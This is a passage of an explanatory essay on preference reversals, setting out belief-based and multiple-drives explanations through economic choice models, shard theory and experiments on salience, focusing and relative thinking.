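# Context-triggered preference reversals as evidence of multiple internal drives

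## Two explanations of a preference reversal

A preference reversal occurs when someone chooses option A over option B, or rates it higher, in one context and does the opposite in another, while the two options stay the same. People, other animals and trained AI systems all show such reversals. They have drawn attention for decades because the standard economic model of choice rules them out. In that model, a chooser has a single ranking of all possible options and takes the highest-ranked one available, so neither the other options available nor the way the options are described should change whether the chooser prefers A or B.

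In the textbook case, a restaurant customer orders chicken when the menu lists only steak and chicken, but orders steak when the menu also lists frog's legs. *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales* (Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler, 2002) takes this example from Luce and Raiffa (1957) and describes two explanations for it.

One explanation is that the customer wanted a good dinner both times and learned something from the longer menu. A kitchen that offers frog's legs probably has a skilled cook, so the steak is more likely to be good. The economist Amartya Sen called this the "epistemic value of the menu". The other explanation is that the customer has two rankings, one for menus with frog's legs and one for menus without. In psychological terms, a cautious drive determines the choice from a plain menu, while an exotic menu triggers an appetite for something richer. On this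 account, the customer wanted the steak more without having learned anything about it.

The *context* is anything that varies between two choices apart from the options themselves, such as wording, cues, other items on offer, the form of the answer, or hunger. A *belief* is the probability an agent gives to some state of the world, such as the kitchen being good. A *goal* is a fixed scale of how good each outcome would be for the agent in each state. A *drive* is an internal disposition towards a particular kind of outcome, and its influence on choice varies with context. On the *single-goal reading* of a reversal, one goal produced both choices, and the context changed the agent's beliefs or attention. On the *multiple-drives reading*, the context changed which drives were active.

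It is sometimes unclear whether the options are the same. Sen describes a guest at a college tea who always takes the second-largest slice of cake. If slices are described only by size, this looks like a reversal, because the guest takes a slice from one plate but passes over the same slice on another plate where it is the largest. The inconsistency disappears if the largest slice is also described as one that looks greedy to take. Kalai and colleagues accept such redescriptions when there is independent reason to think the guest minds looking greedy. Without that requirement, anyone could explain away any reversal by redescribing the options.

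Three families of reversal supply most of the evidence.

*Changed wording.* People judge a medical treatment more favourably when they hear that it has a "90% survival rate" than a "10% mortality rate". *Constructed Preferences, Rationality, and Choice Architecture* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2018) discusses this effect at length. The preference reverses if the survival wording leads people to rank the treatment above an alternative that they ranked higher under the mortality wording, even though the alternative's description has not changed.

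An added cue may reverse a preference. A cue is a sight, sound or smell that accompanies a choice without being one of the options. For example, a drinker who has avoided bars for weeks may order a whisky after seeing something that reminds them of alcohol.

In joint evaluation people judge options side by side, and in separate evaluation they judge each one alone. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) reviews an early experiment on disputes between neighbours. When participants compared two offers, 75% found $600 for themselves and $800 for the neighbour more acceptable than $500 each, but 71% rated the equal split higher when they saw the offers one at a time.

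Reversals between joint and separate evaluation differ from the kind psychologists have studied most, in which people choose one option but put a higher price on the other. Choosing and pricing involve different questions and different response scales. Hsee and colleagues show that a reversal can occur even when the question and scale stay the same and the only change is whether people evaluate the options together or separately.

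### The two readings as formulas

On the single-goal reading, the value of an option is its expected worth, given what the context leads the agent to believe:

V(x, c) = Σₛ P(s | c) · u(x, s)

Here x is the option, c the context and s a possible state of the world. P(s | c) is the probability the agent gives to that state in that context, and u(x, s) is how good x would be if s were true. The function u never changes. (A version built on attention also keeps the goal fixed, and lets context change how much weight each feature of an option receives.)

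On the multiple-drives reading, the value of an option is a sum over drives:

V(x, c) = Σₖ aₖ(c) · uₖ(x)

Each drive k has its own scale uₖ(x) for how much it favours x, and an activation aₖ(c) for how strong it is in context c.

Some invented numbers for the restaurant show how close the formulas are. Suppose steak is worth 10 to the customer if the kitchen is good and 0 if it is bad, while chicken is worth 6 and 5. With the short menu, the customer thinks the chance of a good kitchen is 0.3. Steak then has an expected value of 3 and chicken 5.3, so the customer orders chicken. Seeing frog's legs on the menu raises the chance to 0.8, which brings steak to 8 and chicken to 5.8, so the customer orders steak. The same numbers can also describe two drives. Steak scores 10 and chicken 6 on appetite for rich food, and they score 0 and 5 on caution. If the short menu activates appetite at 0.3 and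 caution at 0.7, and the frog's legs change those figures to 0.8 and 0.2, the totals are the same as before.

In the single-goal explanation, the number that changes with context is a probability, which is the customer's estimate of a fact about the kitchen. It can be wrong, it should change with evidence, and it should affect everything else the customer does that depends on the kitchen, such as recommending the restaurant to a friend. In the multiple-drives explanation, the number is a drive's activation, which isn't an estimate of anything. If the customer learns from a credible source that the cook is excellent, the single-goal explanation predicts that they will order steak from either menu. Under the multiple-drives explanation, they may still order as they did before.

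Under the traditional, static test of consistency, a person is consistent if their choice stays the same when the context changes. McKenzie and colleagues propose a dynamic test, under which a person is consistent if the effect of context on their choice matches the effect of context on their beliefs combined with the effect of those beliefs on their preferences. Their explanation of the survival and mortality wording shows why context might change beliefs. Speakers are more likely to call a container "half empty" if it used to be full, and more likely to quote a treatment's survival rate if it saves more patients than the older treatment did. A listener who hears "90% survival" therefore has some reason to think the treatment compares well with other treatments. A rival explanation in terms of drives would be that the word "mortality" activates a dread of death, whatever the listener believes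 about the treatment.

Having several drives does not by itself produce a reversal. If the activations never change, the weighted sum is a single fixed scale, and the agent ranks the options the same way everywhere. Kalai and colleagues make a similar point about menus, using two people who both seem to have a moral motive and a selfish one. The first does the most moral thing available unless it requires too much sacrifice, and then does whatever is best for themselves. Adding a very noble act that requires great sacrifice to the menu can make this person act selfishly, so their choices can reverse, and explaining them takes two rankings rather than one. The second person turns selfish only when no available act meets some moral standard, and a single ranking explains all of their choices.

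### What else could produce a reversal

A reversal might be noise. Someone who barely prefers chicken will sometimes order steak, so one switch by one diner is very weak evidence of anything. Repeated choices are better evidence, because random error has limits. Natenzon (2016), in *Preference reversal or limited sampling*, sets them out for data in which the chooser picks B over A in more than half of trials with two options, and picks A in more than half once C joins them. Biologists have reported irrational mate choice of this general kind in túngara frogs. Suppose each option has a fixed utility plus a random error. To win against both B and C, A must at least beat B, so

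P(A beats B and C) ≤ P(A beats B).

If errors do not depend on the menu, and A is chosen less than half the time when B is the only alternative, adding C cannot raise A's share above half. Simple noise of this kind therefore cannot produce the reversal. Natenzon instead suggests limited sampling, in which an animal has perfectly stable tastes but has gathered only a little information about each option. On this account, the frogs could have a single goal, and their partial knowledge, rather than multiple drives, would explain the reversal.

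An apparent preference reversal can also come from a misunderstanding, and this is probably common. A participant who rejects a treatment because they misread "10% mortality" as 10% survival hasn't reversed a preference, because they were judging a different treatment from the one offered. Misunderstandings are more likely when the options are unfamiliar, and McKenzie and colleagues note that experimenters often ask people to judge things they have never encountered, sometimes with attributes the experimenter made up.

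Habit is another possible explanation. A context can trigger a learned movement without any preference for an outcome, as when someone reaches for a light switch where it used to be. To an observer, a habit triggered by a single cue can look just like a drive. The two should differ when the usual movement stops working or its result is no longer worth having. A drive for an outcome can produce a different movement that achieves it, while a habit repeats the usual one.

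### Shard theory

In 2022 the AI alignment researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed shard theory, a version of the multiple-drives reading that also explains where the drives come from. A shard is an influence on decisions that past reinforcement built and certain contexts activate. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Turner was a postdoctoral researcher, gives friendship as an example. A person sees a friend smile, and the brain's reward circuitry responds. Credit assignment then strengthens the thoughts that led up to the smile, such as deciding to meet the friend or to tell a joke. After enough such episodes, the person has a tendency towards friendly acts that becomes active in situations like the ones that formed it.

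*Shard Theory* (Udell, 2022) traces the same process from birth. A baby moving more or less at random gets a lollipop onto its tongue. The sugar activates inborn reward circuitry, which strengthens whatever the brain was computing just beforehand, including a link between seeing a bright red disc and reaching. The next red lollipop activates that link, the reach succeeds, and the link grows stronger. If crying brings lollipops within reach, crying becomes part of the learned sequence. The credit assignment is crude, so it also strengthens irrelevant twitches, which survive at most as tics. Udell thus gives drives and value-free habits a common origin. A shard differs from such a habit in that it has kept earning reward across many situations and has gathered supporting routines.

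In the formula, the context sets how active each shard is, and each shard favours its own kind of outcome. Udell treats each shard as a term in a utility function too large for a brain to hold whole. If the shards compromised perfectly, the person would behave almost like a single-minded maximiser. In Udell's example of the drinker, they fall short of this. The other shards together keep the person away from anything to do with alcohol, but the alcohol shard takes over once a reminder gets through. Pope and Turner conjecture that many human biases arise this way, because different circumstances activate thinking that serves different values.

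Udell acknowledged that the theory had no tidy explanation for how people get better over a lifetime at learning from old mistakes, sometimes long after any reward or punishment. Udell also thought that, on priors, the theory would probably fail.

Critics soon raised the more basic objection that almost any agent's behaviour can be divided into fragments that operate in particular contexts, even if the agent is perfectly rational. Finding such fragments therefore doesn't show whether shard theory is right. The theory also needs the fragments to differ in what they value, as a juice shard and an ice-cream shard would, whereas a rational agent's fragments would differ only in skill or knowledge. One critic doubted this from introspection, and complained that the theory neither defined a shard precisely nor gave a procedure for finding one. Turner has agreed that the theory needs more precision,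 and later analysed the internals of a maze-solving network partly to provide it.

Economists had already proved a version of this difficulty. Kalai and colleagues show that any pattern of choices among N options can be explained with at most N − 1 rankings, and they conclude that the explanation means less the more rankings it uses. *Rationalizing Choice with Multi-Self Models* studies agents who combine several utility functions in a way that depends on the menu, which is closer to the drives formula. Under one added assumption, such a model generically needs at most five "reasons" for every "mistake". A researcher who can add drives freely can therefore fit the multiple-drives reading to any reversal, so it is fair for critics to demand evidence for drives besides the reversal that prompted the explanation.

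In a 2023 interview with Pope on the podcast AXRP, the host Daniel Filan observed that people also come up with plans because the plans are familiar or easy, which seems to have little to do with values. Pope replied that values stand out largely because other people endorse them and because we endorse them ourselves on reflection. This criterion may suit moral commitments, but it seems a poor fit for the drinker, who would disown the craving that just determined how they spent the evening. It is also hard to see how to apply it to a frog.

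### Predicting an agent in a new context

Both explanations can fit every recorded choice and still predict different choices in a new setting. If the diner has one goal, a forecaster needs to know that goal and what the diner will believe in the new restaurant, and accurate information about the kitchen should remove the reversal. If the diner has several drives, the forecaster needs to know which ones the new restaurant will activate, and will miss any drive that was inactive in every observed setting. An agent with several drives may also choose its contexts with those drives in mind. Udell's examples are people who avoid heroin, or turn down a prestigious law school, because they foresee which motives the experience would strengthen.

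AXRP introduced its interview with Pope by asking whether superhuman AI will look like coherent utility optimisation or "a mishmash of contextually activated desires". The answer determines how far testers can generalise from a result. If a single goal lies behind a system's good conduct in one setting, testers can use that conduct to predict what it will do in the next, provided they know what it will believe there. They would have to test the next setting separately if the conduct came from a drive that the first test itself activated.

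## What choices alone can and cannot show

The two readings can produce identical choice frequencies. For example, an agent sees one of two cues and then picks A or B. The world is in one of two states. Picking A earns a reward of 1 in the first state, picking B earns 1 in the second, and a wrong pick earns nothing. Over many trials, the agent picks A 80% of the time after cue 1 and 20% of the time after cue 2.

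A logistic choice rule turns values into choice frequencies:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · [V(A) − V(B)]))

The number β is the agent's precision. When β is 0, the agent picks at random, and as β grows, the agent picks the more valuable option more reliably. If β is 2, an agent that picks A 80% of the time must value A about 0.69 more than B, and one that picks A 20% of the time must value A about 0.69 less than B.

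Changed beliefs can produce that gap. If the agent gives probability p to the first state, A is worth p and B is worth 1 − p, so beliefs of about 0.85 after cue 1 and 0.15 after cue 2 fit the data. Two drives, one towards A and one towards B, fit equally well if the agent thinks the states are equally likely after either cue, so that A and B have the same expected payoff. Cue 1 then activates the drive towards A by 0.69 more than the drive towards B, and cue 2 does the opposite. The two models give every possible record of these choices the same probability, so more trials of the same kind cannot separate them.

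A different kind of trial can distinguish the belief model from the drive model. The experimenter tells the agent that both states are equally likely after either cue. The belief model then predicts that the agent will pick A 50% of the time after both cues, while the drive model still predicts 80% and 20%. This only works if the agent believes the announcement. If the announcement moves the agent's beliefs only to 0.6 and 0.4, the belief model predicts about 60% and 40%, and an experimenter who assumed full belief would mistake the remaining reversal for evidence of drives.

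### Fitting rankings to choices

Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler's short proof that N − 1 rankings can explain any choices among N options shows that we may learn little about the agent from such an explanation. Let b be any option that the agent does not choose from the full menu. Each of the other N − 1 options gets a ranking that puts it first and b second. If the agent chooses something other than b, the ranking headed by that option explains the choice. If the agent chooses b, the menu must lack at least one option, and b is the best available choice in the ranking headed by a missing option. This construction works for any agent, including one that rolls dice once for each menu and sticks to the result.

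Kalai and colleagues also prove that, as the number of options N grows, the share of possible choice patterns that fewer than N − 1 rankings can explain shrinks to zero. An agent whose choices among many options fit just two rankings is therefore unusual, and the fit is some evidence of structure. But the number of rankings is a poor guide to the number of drives. If a diner always orders the second-cheapest wine, explaining the orders takes three rankings for a list of eight wines and ten for a list of 1,024, although the belief that the cheapest wine is undrinkable would explain them all. The rankings also can't show which of the two readings is right, because a menu may switch the agent from one ranking to another by activating a drive or, as with the frog's legs, by providing information.

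Context can include things other than the menu. In *(A, f)*, Salant and Rubinstein (2008) model choices that depend on the order of names on a ballot, the default option, advertising or mood. In one family of their models, each context triggers a ranking and the agent picks the top-ranked option. This is close to the multiple-drives reading, with one drive controlling choice at a time. Now suppose an observer knows what the agent picked from each menu but not in which context. If choices from overlapping menus meet a certain consistency condition, the observer's record is identical to that of an agent with a single ranking that allows ties.

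Sometimes the choices do rule out a single ranking. One of Salant and Rubinstein's agents ranks x above y and y above z, but picks the best option in a good mood and the worst in a bad mood. This agent never picks y when offered all three options, but sometimes picks it when offered only y and one of the others. No single ranking produces these choices, because some option would have to rank above y for y never to be picked from all three, and y would then never be picked when paired with that option. But even these choices are consistent with a single goal if context can change beliefs. An agent that always wants the best option, but in a bad mood believes the worst option is the best, would choose in the same way.

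Another of Salant and Rubinstein's agents considers only the first few options that catch its attention and picks the one it likes best. An observer who doesn't know how many options the agent considered can recover only the pairs on which the order of attention and the order of preference agree, and can't tell which order is which. Knowing the number lets the observer distinguish the two orders using choices between two options. When the agent considers only one option, its choice shows which it notices first, and when it considers both, its choice shows which it prefers. Recording the context therefore helps a good deal, but it doesn't settle the question about drives, because they define a frame as information that is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options, and the single-goal explanation of many reversals is that the context was relevant.

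### Trading beliefs against utilities

Economists usually infer beliefs from bets. Someone who would rather win $100 if it rains than $100 if it stays dry presumably thinks rain is more likely, but they may instead need the money more when it rains because their roof leaks. Tsakas (2025) describes this as a foundational problem, because choices between bets identify an agent's beliefs only if the observer assumes in advance that a prize is worth the same in every state.

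*A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* gives the formula for the trade-off. Start with probabilities π(s) and a utility u(x) that does not depend on the state. Choose any positive number γ(s) for each state, and define

π̂(s) = π(s) · γ(s) / E(γ)  and  û(x, s) = u(x) / γ(s)

where E(γ) is the average of γ under the original probabilities. Multiplying the new probability by the new utility cancels γ(s), so every option keeps its old expected utility apart from a constant factor, and the agent makes the same choices.

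In the two-cue example, a belief of 0.85 with a win worth 1 in either state is equivalent to a belief of 0.5 with a win worth about 1.69 in the first state and 0.31 in the second. The second description is the drive model, in which the two win values swap after cue 2. An observer will conclude that the cue changed the agent's beliefs if they assume that a win is always worth 1, or that it changed what the agent wanted if they assume that the beliefs stayed at 0.5.

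Tsakas assumes that the agent has an actual belief, which the observer cannot see directly. The dispute between the two readings depends on an assumption like this, because if a belief were just a number in whichever formula fitted the choices, nothing beyond the choices could make one formula right and another wrong.

There is some disagreement over what else an observer needs. *Do bets reveal beliefs?* argues that any complete solution has to use preferences that extend beyond choices. Lu (2019), in *Bayesian Identification*, shows that choice frequencies can reveal both beliefs and state-dependent utilities if the observer sees the agent choose under two information treatments, one strictly more informative than the other. Lu's method still uses choices, but it adds a controlled change in what the agent knows and relies on a Bayesian model of how the agent uses information. This is encouraging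 for experiments on reversals, because changing what participants know is usually much easier than observing their beliefs.

### Agents of unknown rationality

Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer an agent's goals from its behaviour, with the goals represented as a reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide an agent into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all of the agent's biases. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. Behaviour alone therefore can't identify the reward function, even if the agent is observed in more environments.

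The simplest explanation of an agent's choices may not be the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and find that some absurd explanations are about as simple as any can be. In one, the agent wants nothing and just behaves as it does. In another, it is perfectly rational and wants to perform exactly the actions it performs. In a third, it wants the opposite and always does the worst thing by its own standards. An explanation that people would find reasonable is probably more complex, because it has to specify each bias in detail. For example, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affect how much they will pay for goods, and a full account would have to explain why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The claim that reasonable explanations are more complex is a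 plausible conjecture.

The result applies to experimental controls too, because an agent's response to a control is also behaviour. An agent that keeps choosing 80% and 20% after the announcement might have a single goal and a planner that ignores announcements. To rule this out, the experimenter has to assume something like "this agent acts on information it accepts". Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, and suggest that people must share many of them because they often agree about what others want and when others are irrational. An experimenter can at least check that the agent uses similar announcements when no cue is present. If it does, a planner that ignores them only after a cue starts to look contrived.

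### A test that uses the true state

In a laboratory, the experimenter often knows the true state on each trial as well as the choice. Caplin and Martin (2011), in *A Testable Theory of Imperfect Perception*, use this extra information to test for a single utility function combined with Bayesian beliefs. Take all the trials on which an agent chose option x, and work out what it would have gained by choosing some other option y on every one of them. If the switch would have raised its utility, the agent was not making the best use of whatever it perceived. The condition, which they call "no improving action switches", is that for every x and y

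Σₛ P(x, s) · [u(x, s) − u(y, s)] ≥ 0

with at least one of these inequalities strict. P(x, s) is how often choice x and state s occur together. Caplin and Martin prove that some utility function meets the condition if and only if the choices could have come from an agent with that utility function, correct Bayesian beliefs and some private information.

One of their examples looks like a reversal. An agent chooses between two actions, such as picking the top or bottom line of a list, and the better prize is equally likely to be behind either. The agent picks the top line 90% of the time when the better prize is there and 70% of the time when it isn't, so it gets the better prize 90% of the time in one layout but only 30% in the other. Yet the better prize is there 56% of the time when it picks the top line and 75% of the time when it picks the bottom, so switching to the other line would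 not help in either case. The agent may want the same prize throughout but see poorly and lean towards the top line.

An agent fails the condition if the better prize is on the top line 80% of the time and the agent chooses each line half the time, regardless of where that prize is. It would do better by choosing the top line every time it now chooses the bottom. If it preferred the other prize, it would do better by switching the other way. Only an agent indifferent between the prizes would gain nothing by switching, and the condition excludes that case by requiring a strict inequality. In Caplin and Martin's experiment, participants made substantial mistakes in every treatment but always satisfied the condition.

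If the observer sees only which prizes the agent obtained, without knowing the state, the condition is much weaker. It requires only that some utility function exists under which the agent does better than picking at random from every menu. An agent can meet this condition even if it always picks one option from a pair but never picks that option when a third is available.

*Framing, Information, and Welfare* (Caplin and Martin, 2020) extends the full test to choices made under different descriptions. In a hypothetical case, employees choose between a cheap health plan and an expensive one that has better access to doctors half the time. When it does, 20% choose the cheap plan under the normal description and 70% under a plain-language description, so the majority reverses. When access is the same, the figures are 80% and 90%. One set of values can explain all four numbers. For instance,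 employees might prefer the expensive plan when it has better access and prefer the cheap one equally strongly when it doesn't. The plain-language description would then have left them worse informed about access to doctors, without changing what they wanted.

Passing the test doesn't show that beliefs produced the choices. Suppose cue 1 accompanies the first state 85% of the time, and cue 2 accompanies the second state just as often. The drive model's agent then picks the paying option on 71% of trials and passes, even though it thinks the states are equally likely. Failing doesn't establish drives either, because an agent with one goal can update its beliefs incorrectly or choose carelessly. Even the belief model's agent fails if the cue is its only information and the experimenter applies the test to each cue separately. After cue 1, it picks B on a fifth of trials, although A would pay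 85% of the time.

### If context is part of the goal

Someone who favours single goals can always write U(x, c) = Σₖ aₖ(c) · uₖ(x) and call U the agent's one goal. The restaurant customer then has a fixed liking for steak on menus with frog's legs and a separate fixed liking for steak on menus without them. The algebra is correct, but a goal of this kind is compatible with any choices, including a reversal that persists after the agent has learned every relevant fact. It is also the same model as the multiple-drives reading, so it is not an alternative explanation.

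One reason to keep context out of the description of outcomes is that people usually keep what they chose after the context has gone. Jian (2025), in *Preference Ordering and the Epistemic Peril of Comparison*, imagines a snobbish buyer who sees a Jaguar as an impressive status symbol only when comparing it with a very cheap Kia. Treating "a Jaguar next to a Kia" as the outcome would make the buyer look consistent. But the buyer takes home a Jaguar, and may be disappointed with it once the Kia is out of mind. Jian shows that judgments distorted by contrast can still form a complete and consistent ranking, so such a ranking isn't evidence that the agent's view of the options was stable.

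The question is meaningful if the goal covers only the outcomes the agent will get and the states of the world that make them better or worse, and if any exception, such as the guest who minds looking greedy, has independent support. Drives need a similar restriction. There should be few of them, and the activations an experimenter estimates from one set of choices should predict another set. Attention models also need a rule that fixes the weights on features in advance, because weights that vary freely with context reproduce the drives formula.

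Even with restrictions of this sort, the people whose choices reverse are the hardest to interpret. Goldin and Reck (2018) show in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* that, under plausible assumptions, researchers can recover the preferences of people who choose the same way under every description. To extend the conclusion to everyone, a researcher has to know how people's preferences relate to their sensitivity to the description.

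### Controls

Higher stakes can make the reversal larger or smaller in an agent with one goal. If the payoff in the two-cue example triples and beliefs stay at 0.85 and 0.15, the belief model predicts a larger reversal, of about 98% and 2%. If the agent can discover the true state by making an effort, higher stakes should make it choose by the state and rely less on the cue. *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning* (Caplin, Martin and colleagues, 2025) reanalyses an experiment in which participants guessed whether 49 or 51 of 100 balls were red. As the reward for a correct guess rose from 5 to 95 points, each point being a 1% chance of a cash prize, accuracy rose from 67% to 75%. The paper found no strong evidence that larger rewards helped in a different task, judging the size of an angle. If choices don't change at higher stakes, the reason may therefore be only that extra effort didn't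 help.

Random variation in choices needs a separate control. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) points out that random-looking choices can come from different people with different tastes or from one person whose choices vary, and that such data can't test a theory of choice without some model of the randomness. If 80% of a group picks A, each member may pick it 80% of the time, or four in five may always pick it. Repeating the same cue with the same person distinguishes these cases. If each person picks A 80% of the time after cue 1 and 20% after cue 2, independently on each trial, a person's choices will differ between two trials 32% of the time when the cue is the same and 68% of the time when the cues are different.

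The table gives predictions for the two-cue example where the control allows it. These predictions apply to a single goal with changed beliefs. A reversal caused by attention could persist after someone is told the facts, because a person can know every fact about two options and still give most weight to whichever feature stands out.

| Control | One goal, changed beliefs | Changed drives | What could mislead |
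|---|---|---|---|
| State the facts: both states are equally likely after either cue | A chosen 50% of the time after both cues | Still 80% and 20% | The agent may doubt or ignore the announcement |
| Measure beliefs after each cue | Reports of about 0.85 and 0.15 | The same report after both cues | The agent may adjust its report to justify its choice |
| Transplant beliefs: a second participant receives the first one's beliefs and chooses without a cue (a yoked design) | The recipient picks A 80% or 20% of the time, depending on the beliefs received | The recipient picks A about 50% of the time in either case | The cue may have changed a belief that the experimenter didn't measure |
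| Devalue the outcome, for instance by feeding the agent until it is full | The agent works less for that outcome after every cue | A cue can keep the agent working if it activates a drive that the devaluation left intact | A habit could also keep the agent working |
| Raise the stakes: triple the payoff | 98% and 2% if beliefs stay the same; less influence from the cue if effort reveals the state | 80% and 20% if the agent still thinks the states equally likely | A large enough payoff can outweigh the drives once the agent knows the state |
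| Repeat the same context | More disagreement between cues than within a cue | The same prediction | This separates both readings from noise, but not from each other |

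## Salience and attention models that keep a single set of values

Economists have built several models of how attention can reverse a choice even when the buyer knows all the facts. Each model keeps a fixed set of values and adds a rule for how much weight a feature gets at the moment of choice. In the basic versions, that weight depends only on the magnitudes of the available options' features, such as the prices on a wine list.

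### The salience model

Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2013), in *Salience and Consumer Choice*, describe a buyer who thinks a French syrah is about 50% better than an Australian shiraz. In a shop the syrah costs $20 and the shiraz $10, and the buyer takes the shiraz. A few weeks later a restaurant lists the same wines at $60 and $50, and the buyer orders the syrah. The syrah costs $10 more in both places, and the buyer has learned nothing new about either wine.

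Without any distortion, the buyer would value each wine at its quality minus its price, with both measured in dollars. The model then adds salience, which depends on how far a feature lies from the average of everything on offer. One formula for it is

σ(a, ā) = |a − ā| / (a + ā)

where a is the wine's own quality or price and ā is the average. Salience rises as a feature moves away from the average. It falls when the feature and the average rise together, so a $10 gap is more noticeable between cheap wines than between expensive ones.

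The buyer ranks the two features of each wine by salience. The more salient feature gets a weight of 2/(1 + δ) and the less salient one gets 2δ/(1 + δ), where the discount δ lies between 0 and 1. If δ is 1, both weights are 1 and salience does not distort the buyer's valuation. As δ approaches 0, the buyer considers only the more salient feature. The weights depend on the ranking alone, so a price that is slightly more salient than quality gets the same extra weight as one that is far more salient.

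Suppose the syrah has a quality of 30, the shiraz has a quality of 20, and δ is 0.5. The weights are then 4/3 and 2/3. Average quality is 25 in both places, while the average price is 15 in the shop and 55 in the restaurant.

| Wine | Quality | Price | Salience of quality | Salience of price | Weighted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syrah, shop | 30 | 20 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 2/3 × 30 − 4/3 × 20 = −6.7 |
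| Shiraz, shop | 20 | 10 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 2/3 × 20 − 4/3 × 10 = 0 |
| Syrah, restaurant | 30 | 60 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 4/3 × 30 − 2/3 × 60 = 0 |
| Shiraz, restaurant | 20 | 50 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 4/3 × 20 − 2/3 × 50 = −6.7 |

In the shop, price is the salient feature of both wines, and the extra weight on price hurts the syrah more than the other wine. In the restaurant, quality is salient for both, and the extra weight on quality helps the syrah more.

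These numbers make a flip easy because an undistorted buyer would be indifferent between the wines in either place. But with the same prices and the same δ, the flip happens for any syrah quality between 25 and 40, so salience could override a real preference worth up to $5 for the shiraz or up to $10 for the syrah. The calculation assumes that the buyer has already decided to have wine, since an undistorted buyer would lose $30 on either bottle in the restaurant and should buy neither.

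Adding an option can have the same effect as changing prices. Suppose the shop adds a third wine with a quality of 30 that costs $30, which is plainly a worse deal than the syrah. The average price rises to $20, so the syrah's price no longer stands out, while its quality is still a little above average. Its weighted value rises to 26.7, against 0 for the shiraz and −20 for the new wine. The salience model produces this effect even though the buyer already knows the quality of every wine. Some economists instead explain such decoys as information about quality, much as frog's legs on a menu were information about the cook.

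The model also predicts that bad deals of this sort will usually help expensive, high-quality goods but not cheap ones. Bordalo and colleagues cite Heath and Chatterjee's 1995 survey of decoy experiments, which found this asymmetry. The finding counts against explanations based only on a preference for middle options, because that preference would help cheap and expensive goods alike.

### Wide and narrow ranges

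Other models set the weights by the range of each feature, meaning the gap between the best and worst values on offer. An option's weighted value is

V(x, C) = Σₖ w(Δₖ) · uₖ(x)

where C is the set of options under comparison, uₖ(x) is how good option x is on feature k, and Δₖ is the range of uₖ across C. The functions uₖ never change. The models disagree about whether w rises or falls with the range.

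In Kőszegi and Szeidl's *A Model of Focusing in Economic Choice* (2013), people give a feature more weight the more the options differ on it. Someone comparing life in California with life in the Midwest focuses on the weather, where the places differ most, and gives too little weight to the many things that differ less. The model therefore predicts a bias towards options whose advantages are concentrated in one feature. Kőszegi and Szeidl assume that the weights do not affect how good the outcome is for the person, since someone who has moved to California rarely thinks about Midwestern weather. This assumption puts the model firmly within the single-goal reading.

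In *A Model of Relative Thinking*, Bushong, Rabin and Schwartzstein (2019) make the weight w on an attribute fall as the attribute's range Δ across the options grows. A $5,000 difference in salary therefore seems larger when the jobs under consideration pay between $108,000 and $113,000 than when they pay between $68,000 and $153,000. They limit this effect by requiring w(Δ) · Δ to rise with Δ, so that a person who likes apples more than oranges still picks the apple when offered one or the other.

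Neither range model explains the wine flip if the buyer compares only the two wines, because the price range is $10 in both places. If the buyer also considers buying nothing, the price range is $20 in the shop and $60 in the restaurant. Relative thinking then puts less weight on price in the restaurant, which favours the syrah, while focusing puts more weight on price there, which favours the shiraz. The prediction depends on which options the buyer considers, and Bushong and colleagues acknowledge that theories of this type do little to specify those options.

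Bushong and colleagues tested their model of relative thinking with 570 online workers, who ranked four combinations of pay and tedious symbol-counting tasks. Two combinations were the same for everyone: $2.20 for 14 tasks and $2.80 for 18. The other two widened either the range of pay or the range of tasks without changing the average of either. When the range of tasks was wide, 46% ranked the $2.80 job above the $2.20 one, compared with 36% when the range of pay was wide. The model predicts this because four extra tasks should seem like less work when the range of tasks is wide. All the workers had already done five of the tasks, so they had less to infer about the work from the options they were offered.

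Bondi, Csaba and colleagues (2025), in *Range Effects in Economic Choice*, ran a similar experiment with 1,603 participants and did not find the effect. Their fixed contracts paid £2.20 for 9 counting tasks and £2.70 for 12. The share preferring the easier contract was 48% with a wide range of tasks and 47% with a wide range of pay. When they added two other kinds of work to every contract, giving participants four features to weigh, 43% preferred the easier contract with a wide range of counting tasks and 31% with a wide range of pay, as focusing predicts. Each participant saw only one menu, but the gap implies that focusing changed the ranking for at least about 13% of them, sampling error aside.

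Focusing also appeared with two features when participants earned a bonus for answering within 30 seconds. Of these participants, 59% preferred the easier contract when the range of tasks was wide, compared with 50% when the range of pay was wide. This makes the earlier experiment's finding of relative thinking harder to explain. Participants in that experiment had answered faster, in a median of 19 seconds compared with 35, but hurrying people in the new experiment pushed them toward focusing. Bondi and colleagues suspect that the results differed because of the tasks or the people recruited.

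Other experiments are just as divided. Somerville (2022), in *Range-Dependent Attribute Weighting in Consumer Choice*, varied the prices of better and worse versions of several products. Participants bought more when higher prices widened the price range, which supports relative thinking. Somerville estimated that adding a seemingly irrelevant option raised the average participant's willingness to pay by around 17%. Andersson, Ingebretsen Carlson and Wengström (2021), in *Differences Attract*, found the opposite pattern. Their participants were more likely to choose an option after the experimenters added others that widened the range of its strongest feature.

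Range may not be the right quantity. Daviet and Webb, in *A Test of Attribute Normalization vis a Double Decoy Effect*, added a second decoy inside the existing range. A rule based only on range predicts that this won't change how people divide their choices between the main options, but the share choosing the option favoured by the first decoy fell significantly.

Before Bondi and colleagues ran their test, Bushong and colleagues suggested a way to reconcile focusing with relative thinking. People may first decide which features to consider, favouring those with wide ranges, and then judge differences within each feature relative to its range. Focusing would then dominate when there are many features, and relative thinking when there are few. This is plausible, but a model that lets wide ranges raise or lower a weight can fit either result, so researchers need to specify in advance how many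 features, or how little time, will produce the switch.

### Agents who are unsure of their own values

In the models above, people know what each feature is worth to them but weight the features wrongly. In another group of models, people may not know these values. They can learn from context how much they would value an option, even if the context conveys no new facts about the option itself.

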